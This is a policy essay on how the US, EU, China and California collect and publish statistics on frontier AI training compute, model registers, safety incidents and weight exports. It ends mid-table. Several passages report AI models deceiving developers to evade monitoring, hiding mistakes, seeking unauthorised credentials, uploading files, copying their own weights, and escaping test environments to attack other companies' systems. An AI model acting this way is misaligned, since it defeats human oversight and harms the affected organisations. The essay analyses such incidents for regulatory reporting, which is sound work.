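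A company planning to start a training run in August would list it as a plan in its April notification, which looks ahead to 15 October, and again in July. In October it would report the run as an activity of the quarter just ended. Anyone who added up the quarterly counts would count this run three times, so the Bureau would have done better to publish the number of runs in progress on a given date.

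Cluster capacity raises a similar problem. The duty to report fell on anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, so Amazon and Anthropic might both have reported the one Amazon built in Indiana. The rule also covered the foreign branches of American companies, so the total would have measured the capacity those companies controlled worldwide rather than the capacity located in the United States. A count of weight holders would have needed to separate owners from possessors, since a cloud company can store a copy of someone else's model.

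The Bureau was using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Section 705 of the Act prohibits publishing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. This ban arguably doesn't cover a total for a dozen companies, since none of them submitted that total. The Bureau describes its surveys under this authority as a way to "benchmark industry performance", which is hard to do without totals or averages, but it made no provision for publishing any in this case. It asked the public how often companies should report, how it should store the data and where the thresholds should be, but didn't ask what it should release.

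The rule never became final, and the order was revoked just as the reporting duty was beginning to apply to finished models. In September 2024, hardly any model in use had reached 10^26 operations. By April 2025, three months after the revocation, Kumar and Manning counted two publicly available models that had. If the Bureau had published even a count each quarter, that record would have survived the change of president, and outsiders could now compare it with their own estimates.

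### Who should receive which facts

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that governments need to understand how companies build frontier models, but propose that developers report details of current and upcoming training runs, including compute, only to government. Developers would also share safety test results, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. A developer would have to contribute its own safety information before seeing anyone else's, which would give companies a reason to join and prevent free-riding.

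The dividing line is commercial sensitivity, which Kolt and colleagues concede is unclear. A technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard that other companies should know about, but it can also be a capability they would like to copy. Three of the ten authors worked on the paper while at Google DeepMind, which had its own secrets to protect, but the concern is still reasonable.

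The proposal concerns reports from individual companies. Its case for secrecy is much weaker for totals, because rivals could do less with them. Totals would also help the independent experts who are supposed to advise the government on what developers should report. With them, the experts could judge whether the government's compute thresholds are well placed.

The paper also says that to use such reports well, a government needs secure systems, technical knowledge, the power to act, and independence. The public has few ways to judge whether a government has these when everything is confidential. A yearly count of reports received, reports returned as incomplete, and questions left unanswered would give some indication without disclosing anything about a model.

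### Voluntary access in 2026

The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements, such as agreements with developers that let the government test some models before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

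In July the White House sent its draft framework to the leading labs for comment. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that no draft was public by the end of that month. In September six technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump. The accord is also voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

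In a letter to the Senate that same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the companies' models could do. They asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits but not for published statistics, which would be easier to get. Without a compute figure or a new law, the government could immediately publish how many models it has tested before release, how many companies they came from, and how many days the tests took on average.

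### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the current proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and, unlike the 2024 rule, explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. But it uses compute only to decide who has duties. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to publish a report with details including the model's intended uses, languages, restrictions and risk assessments, but not its training compute. Large developers would also have to register certain facts with the Commerce Department, but training compute is not one of them. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers the whole bill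 and includes no duty to report compute or to publish statistics on it.

Outsiders could still estimate how many models above 10^26 had reached the market by counting these reports, since only those models need them. The count would omit models that companies keep for their own use, and developers could delay reports on confidential deployments. It would also omit most of the Claude models that Anthropic released this year, if McCandlish's figures are right.

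The bill would produce even less information about weight transfers. A large developer would have to renew its registration when ownership of a frontier model changed hands, but the form covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. It would not record where the weights go, even when a customer abroad receives a licensed copy. Developers would have to report theft within 72 hours, because unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident. From 2028 a new Under Secretary of Commerce would send Congress and the president an annual report with anonymised totals of such incidents, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to publish it. California's law already provides for a similar report at state level.

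Its most promising provision for compute statistics would require the Under Secretary to review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years and publish a decision, with reasons, on whether to raise it. Giving convincing reasons would be difficult without some evidence of how many models and developers each possible threshold would cover. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but never lower it, even though the review must consider better algorithms, which are Anthropic's reason for wanting the threshold lowered to 10^25.

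Trahan's office outlined revisions to the bill on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no revised text had followed. Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set its computing threshold in dollars. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Under the earlier assumptions about chip prices and utilisation, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 FLOP. It will buy more as computing gets cheaper, so the rule would gradually exempt larger training runs.

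Other bills would send more information to officials. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency access to advanced models before release and to information about their training. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much of their research AI is doing, including estimates of work completed without human review. These figures bear more directly than a FLOP count on the question METR and Tadepalli disagreed about. An evaluator who collected them from several companies could publish an average.

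It is too early to say whether the two newest proposals would require companies to report compute. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November and were still taking advice on the legislative text. They promise safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but do not mention compute or public totals. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as a way to oversee the most advanced AI development, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the bill would require government approval before an advanced model is released. If so, the regulator could at least publish how many applications it received, approved and refused each year.

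## Registers of large models in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the most powerful AI models and keep it up to date, a duty that none of the American bills would create. The duty has applied since August 2025, but as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published a list. Its AI Office, which supervises AI developers, can demand fairly exact figures on training compute, but the public sees only a summary of each model's training data. China publishes the names of hundreds of AI services and a total for national computing capacity, but neither shows how much compute went into any one model.

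### Notification and the missing list

The Act puts extra duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as major cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train (the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the relevant articles). The European Commission can amend this threshold without the full legislative procedure.

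The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must supply the evidence. Developers plan their training compute in advance, so the notification will often be due before training has finished. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer whose model is designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months.

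These notifications would be a good source of statistics. Each year, the Commission could publish how many it had received and how many developers had received an exception, without naming any models. It would have to explain that some of the models were still in training and might never be released.

The Commission has a separate duty to publish the list. Article 52 doesn't require the list to include compute figures, dates or developers' names, and the Commission may leave out confidential business information. A list of model names alone would still be useful. Except for any models designated on other grounds, every model on it would have passed 10^25 FLOP, and forecasters would finally have a total to check their predictions against. Secrecy is a good reason to omit a model that nobody outside the company knows about, but not one that is already on sale, since the entry would reveal only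 that its training compute was above a threshold that many models have passed.

The transition rules explain at most part of the delay. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so they might reasonably be missing for now, but newer models have no grace period. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, citing an internal document, that the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating models, but the Commission doesn't need those criteria to list models that crossed the compute threshold.

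Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Omnibus package, but the official text shows no change to Article 52. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning certain uses of AI in sensitive areas, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as scheduled.

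### The documentation form

Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, even for models far below 10^25 FLOP. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they present systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, includes a form for this documentation. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must meet the documentation requirement another way.

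The *Model Documentation Form* has separate columns for the AI Office, for the national authorities that supervise AI products, and for "downstream" companies that build products on the model. The same fact often appears in two versions, an exact one for the AI Office and a vaguer one for everyone else:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
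| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under 1 month to over 6 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, two significant figures | Same | Nothing | Nothing |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | Same eight ranges | Nothing |
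| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing | A broad range, in a separate summary |
| Release dates | First release anywhere and EU release | Same | Same | EU release only, in the separate summary |
| How users get the model | Yes, with the level of access | Same | Routes open to them | Not required |

The last column is nearly empty because the code only encourages developers to consider publishing what they have documented. They must publish only the summary, which the Act itself requires, and a contact address that the AI Office and downstream companies can use.

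Downstream companies receive the information meant for them without having to ask, but the AI Office receives items only on request. Each request must state a legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary for the Office's work. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The exact figures therefore stay in the developers' own files, and the code requires developers to keep them for ten years after a model's release. To publish a yearly total, the AI Office would have to ask every developer for its compute figure, and it isn't obvious that compiling statistics would count as necessary.

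When the AI Office asks for these figures, it can check them against each other. The form's sample entries, which illustrate the format, include 4×10^5 days of A100 time plus 2×10^5 days of H100 time, and a training compute of 2.4×10^25 FLOP. At peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.8×10^25 operations in that time. The samples aren't meant to describe the same model, but a developer that filed both would be claiming 86% utilisation, when 20% to 60% is usual. Even if the developer had rounded both chip figures down as far as the form allows, utilisation would be about 71%, which is still high enough to justify a follow-up question from the AI Office.

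Energy offers a further check. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so 2×10^5 days of H100 time would use up to 3,400 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling or the rest of the machine. But a developer may enter "N/A" if its cloud company hasn't supplied the necessary information, and the Commission has put off writing a standard method for estimating energy, according to the internal document that Bertuzzi saw. Until it does, each developer describes its own method. (Data centres in Europe report their energy use separately.)

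The ranges given to national authorities reveal more in combination than they do separately. Suppose a model has between 50 billion and 100 billion parameters and its developer reports 2×10^13 training tokens, to one significant figure. The six-operations formula then puts the training compute between about 4.5×10^24 and 1.5×10^25 FLOP. That range is little more than threefold, whereas the order of magnitude that the developer reports leaves a tenfold range. Anyone choosing bands for publication has to consider them together, because readers will combine them.

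Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* describes an indicative test under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An official count would therefore exclude most versions fine-tuned by outside companies. Developers state the level of access they offer, so the AI Office could count the models with open weights, but it could not learn from the form how many copies exist or which countries they are in.

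### A summary in broad ranges

The Act requires one public document about each general-purpose model, a summary of the content used to train it. All developers, including open-source developers, must publish this summary following the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, but it also contains the only official figure on a model's scale available to the public.

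Developers report that figure for text by ticking one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is ten thousand times the bottom, and the highest range has no upper limit. The 100-billion-parameter model from the first section, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would fall in the highest range, as would a model trained on five times as many. Readers who also knew the first model's parameter count could calculate that its training took at least 6×10^24 FLOP. But they usually don't know the parameter count of a closed-weight model, so they can't make a usable estimate of its compute from the range.

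The bands protect the size of a developer's dataset by being so wide that they are useless for comparing large models, since those near the frontier are likely to fall in the same band. Dividing the highest range at 30 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would separate these models and still leave each figure uncertain by a factor of about three. The eight parameter ranges in the confidential form are already much narrower than this.

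### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) made the first systematic check in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026, they searched developers' websites, model pages and technical reports. They found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that followed the template's structure but didn't say it was meant as a summary. They found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

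They broke the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the developer had given its name and, separately, its contact details. An answer scored 1, 0.5 or 0, multiplied by a weight for its importance. Questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness went into a *transparency* score, and those about accessibility and comprehension into a *usefulness* score. The results were:

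| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Small and mostly open projects scored far higher than Microsoft, which undercuts any claim that the template is too burdensome. But a developer can score well without revealing much. Bria AI, for example, trained only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data. One researcher scored each summary and another then verified the scores with the first, so the absence of recorded disagreements is weaker evidence than it would be if both had scored alone. The researchers also couldn't compare the summaries with the training data itself.

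*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article by the researchers about their study, concludes that every summary except Microsoft's met the legal requirements. That may be right, but the scores alone can't establish it. They measure quality rather than compliance, because they treat optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who volunteer more.

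Blankvoort and Pandit belong to the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the work. A few days after enforcement began, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported average grades of about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many developers named Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, without saying which edition they had used. No developer listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the template requires this. Google covered whole families of models in one document. Some statements were too vague to show what the developer had done. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may" take a certain step to filter illegal content.

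The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries, which it lists in *GPAI Training Transparency*. Of the 64 it has graded, 15 received a B or better for transparency, 46 a C or C+, and three a D or D+. For usefulness, 27 received a D+ or worse, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Small European and open-source developers still receive the best grades.

The lab also lists 46 models, including 14 from Google, that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. Adding 80 and 46 doesn't give the number of general-purpose models on the European market, because some summaries cover several models and the lists have large gaps. Neither list includes OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, or any model from Alibaba or Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The lists also mix frontier models with very small ones, and the summaries don't identify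 the models above 10^25 FLOP.

### What enforcement has changed

Before August, the AI Office could do little more than encourage companies to comply. In March, an official complained that the larger developers were reluctant to share information, including the compulsory summaries (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Office can now demand documents, test models itself, fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and have models withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office still prefers private "technical compliance dialogues" and will use these powers when dialogue fails.

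The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely to be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. One set concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission has not named the recipients.

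The number of summaries the lab could find has roughly doubled since enforcement began, from 39 to 80. In August MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent now have them too. The timing suggests that pressure from the AI Office helped, although nobody outside the office knows which companies it contacted. The number of models without a summary has also risen, from 20 to 46, so the share of models on the lab's own lists with a summary fell from 66% to 63%. That comparison is rough, because the lab has searched more widely over time and 12 of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade are for Microsoft models, several of them old and small. Still, there is no clear sign that developers are catching up on summaries for the models they release.

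The European Commission is also unlikely to establish whether the summaries are true. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission won't audit the training content, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from the scientific panel.

### China's service lists and capacity totals

Unlike Europe, China has an official public register of models, though it was built for a different purpose. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes each service's model name, the company and its province, and the date of registration. It counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. Local authorities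 had registered another 105 applications that only called a model already in the register. Both numbers have grown since.

The register doesn't list parameter counts or training compute, so a chatbot for one hospital chain counts the same as DeepSeek's main model. A company may register several services, and it need not register models developed only for its own staff or for customers abroad. The growth from 64 services to 302 in one year shows that many more Chinese companies were offering generative AI, but not how many were training large models, since a company can fine-tune an existing open-weight model and register the result.

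Chinese officials also publish a total for the country's computing capacity. At the end of 2024 it was 280 EFLOPS, of which about 90 came from "intelligent computing", meaning hardware suited to AI. The total measures speed (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second), so converting it into training compute requires knowing how long the machines ran, how busy they were and what they were doing.

Running all year at 40% of peak, 90 EFLOPS of capacity would perform about 1.1×10^27 operations. That would be enough for 110 training runs of 10^25 FLOP, or for two runs the size of Grok 4's. The chips could also all be used to answer customers' questions, leaving no capacity for training. The official total doesn't show how the capacity is divided between these uses, and it excludes the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

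Measured capacity also depends on numerical precision, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Officials have generally stated the national total for 32-bit arithmetic, so the same machines could do several times more training than the calculation above suggests. If a government switched to reporting 16-bit performance, its reported capacity could multiply even if no new chips were installed.

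For someone who wants to know about large models, the two systems fail in different places:

| Question | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| How many large models are there? | No official count; researchers have found 80 summaries, for models of all sizes | An official count of services, for models of all sizes |
| How large are they? | A very broad range for training data | Nothing for each model; only national capacity |
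| Who makes them? | Each summary names the developer, if readers can find it | The register names the company and its province |

China's register is better for finding out who offers AI services, because readers don't have to search dozens of company websites. European law reveals slightly more about scale, even for Chinese companies. DeepSeek's European summary received only a D+ for transparency, but China's register has no field for training data. The EU could also improve its disclosure much more quickly, since the Commission already receives notifications of models above 10^25 FLOP and is legally required to publish the list. China would first have to start collecting compute figures, or publishing them if it already collects them privately.

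## California's anonymised summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) requires officials to publish yearly totals from AI companies' confidential reports, which the federal government never did with the reports it collected. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The totals will cover serious safety incidents, not training compute or weight transfers. The act is still a useful test of whether officials can publish informative figures about so few companies without identifying any of them.

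### What companies publish and what they file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must therefore add the operations from all stages together, while the federal rule proposed in 2024 left unclear whether they had to. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

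| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Transparency report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services |
| Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services |
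| Yearly summary of incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature and governor |
| Yearly summary of whistleblower reports | Attorney General | Legislature and governor |

The safety framework describes how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also describes how the company protects unreleased model weights. The transparency report gives a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. No developer has to publish a figure for training compute.

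Counting transparency reports won't reliably show how many models have passed 10^26 FLOP either. A developer can put the required information in a system card, the document that companies often publish with a new model, and companies write these cards for smaller models too. McCandlish says most of the Claude models released this year were below 10^26 FLOP, so a count of Anthropic's cards would be much too high.

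Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. But the law requires this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a company could say very little about a removed passage if it thought even a description would help an attacker.

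The confidential reports go through an online portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Summaries of risks from internal use are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

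Journalists can't get any of these reports, or reports from whistleblowers, through a public-records request. The law exempts them from the California Public Records Act because releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Officials can share incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. For everyone else, the yearly summaries may be the only official account of what companies reported.

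### The yearly incident report

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law prohibits it from releasing.

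No first edition exists yet. The entry in the State of California's online register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a first due date of 1 January 2027 and lists no filing. The law requires the Office to send the report to the Legislature and the governor but does not separately require it to publish the report. However, the register has a space for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read it.

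The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

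Only incidents involving frontier models must be reported. If a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP caused a death, its developer would be encouraged but not required to report it. A count of zero in January would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

The count will also depend on how the Office works. It covers incidents that officials have reviewed, so an incident reported in December might appear a year later. Officials must review reports from developers but may choose which reports from the public they review, so a more diligent office could produce a higher total. The Office may also accept a federal reporting scheme in place of California's if it is at least as strict, even if companies using that scheme send nothing to California. The state's count could then fall to zero because companies had started reporting to the federal government instead. The Office could avoid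 most of this confusion by publishing the dates the count covers, the number of reports received and the number still under review.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The study warns that California will shape its oversight for years through its early choices about which companies to cover, how much detail to require in safety frameworks and how to sort incident information. It also says the state will need to make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Some of the study's contributors have since taken jobs in government or at AI companies, one at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic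 and a third at OpenAI.

Checks on the incident total are fairly weak. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that late changes to the bill removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The total therefore starts with what companies choose to report, although they can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. The Attorney General's separate summary of whistleblower reports may help. If the incident total were zero in a year when ten employees had reported dangers or violations, legislators would have good reason to ask why, even though the two totals measure different things.

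### How anonymous is a small count?

The law does not define "anonymized" or set a minimum number of incidents or companies for each published figure. No public list of covered companies exists, but there can't be many of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published safety policies. Some of these have probably never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and the list may omit companies that have.

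Suppose eight companies are covered and the Office reports one case of a model deceiving its developer. A reader who knows nothing else has a one-in-eight chance of guessing which company it was. If three companies have said publicly that they had no such incident, the chance rises to one in five. Each of the seven companies that weren't involved can also rule itself out.

The more detail a summary gives, the easier it is to guess which incidents it covers. Incident reports include the date and whether the incident was associated with internal use. If the Office divided its total into four kinds of incident, two settings (internal use or not) and four quarters, the table would have 32 cells. With six incidents, at least 26 cells would be empty, and most of the others would probably contain a single case. A reader who remembered a news story from March could easily match it to the right cell.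 Annual totals by kind and, separately, by setting would reveal much less.

Companies' own disclosures can affect which company readers suspect when they see an anonymised incident. In September 2026 OpenAI voluntarily described six incidents from the previous six months, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. In some, models had hidden mistakes, sought credentials they weren't authorised to have or uploaded files to the public internet. Most of the six probably don't meet California's definition. But if the state's report included a case of deception, many readers would suspect OpenAI first because it had disclosed the most, even if another company was responsible.

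Anonymity matters more for cases of deception, which may be known only inside the company, than for incidents involving death or injury, many of which will be in the news anyway. Even for deception, a yearly total would reveal little about how a company's model works or how to attack it. The main risk is to the company's reputation, which is not among the law's grounds for leaving information out. The Office therefore has no obvious reason to withhold the total, provided it keeps the details broad.

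### A theft that injures nobody

If a criminal group copies the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to California. The first kind of incident requires death or bodily injury. The second kind concerns what a model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, and here a person copied the files. A fall in the developer's share price wouldn't make the theft reportable either, because the law excludes it from damage to property.

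If a model deceived its developer to copy its own weights to an outside server, this might be reportable as the fourth kind of incident, even if no one was injured. The developer would still have to judge that the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law's whistleblower chapter defines incidents more broadly, to include theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property. But it uses that definition only to determine which employees it protects, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents. A security engineer may therefore be protected, but the company still has no duty to report the theft.

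The injury requirement makes the yearly total a poor measure of weight transfers. Someone could use stolen weights for years before anyone was injured, and by then the developer might not be able to trace the injury to the stolen copy. The federal FRONTIER Act would not have this gap, and California could close its own by removing the requirement for weights.

### The November proposals

Newsom began to reconsider the definition after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of tighter rules wanted the law to cover more incidents like these. On 18 September, Newsom ordered agencies to recommend changes within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026)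 reports that the agencies had to consider how to include loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The report recommends compulsory safety standards, independent oversight, and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. It also recommends shortening the usual deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to two. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt.

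A broader definition would make the yearly count more informative and safer to publish. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's press release on the report, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments. If several companies had contributed to a total of 40, readers would find it much harder to connect any one case to a company. But the count would jump in the year the definition changed, so the Office should keep publishing the narrower count alongside the new one for a few years.

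The proposal closest to compute statistics would, CalMatters reports, require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Wiblin describes quarterly reports on how companies divide their computing, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. Neither source describes a duty to publish the figures, but the state could combine them into totals if companies reported them in a common format.

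Officials would then have evidence on the dispute between METR and Tadepalli over research compute. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting by frontier companies on the compute they give to experiments directed by AI. Anthropic did disclose in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that it takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result, mainly with human review. That figure doesn't measure how much compute the work requires.

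The state would also gain the power to cap the share of computing used for automated research. Companies near the cap would then have a reason to label research as something else, so Wiblin wants a legal definition of AI research that prevents this. Any statistics the state published from these reports could understate research for the same reason.

The 10^26 threshold is also due for review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model. Unlike the review in the federal FRONTIER Act, this one could lead to a lower threshold. The Department must also consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered, which is difficult with a compute threshold because they often have to guess a model's training compute. Publishing the number of models above 10^25 and 10^26 would help,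 but the law doesn't require companies to report the figures needed to count them.

Only the Legislature can adopt these changes. It returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that a law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028, unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure or in a special session. The first yearly report will therefore use the old definition, and the second may too.

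### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. New York has opened a register of these developers. The state could publish the number registered, which would help readers judge how many companies might be behind a count of incidents.

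If all three states published incident totals, adding them together could overcount incidents, because a company operating in all three might report the same one three times. The states' definitions may also differ. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules, found that American states disagree on key definitions and on what their laws should cover. A shared ID number for each incident, visible only to officials, would let the states remove duplicates before publishing a national total.

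## Closed weights crossing borders: export controls and licence statistics

In January 2025 the US government came close to creating an official record of weight transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its list of controlled items. Developers would have needed a licence to send them abroad, and officials would have learned from each application which weights were going where. BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply, and formally repealed it in November 2026. Between those two decisions, the government used its export powers to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. The order mostly affected people who had never held a copy of the weights.

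### Classification 4E091

American export rules give controlled items classification numbers, which help determine when an exporter needs a licence. The 2025 rule created number 4E091 for the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule excluded published weights, since anyone could already download them.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the rule focused on weights. A model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, while training new weights can be much harder. Officials feared that thieves or middlemen could send weights stored abroad to China, and they saw some risk even in allied countries. But they accepted that American developers might need copies abroad to serve foreign customers well.

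The licence requirement applied to every destination and to three kinds of movement:

| Movement | Meaning | Example |
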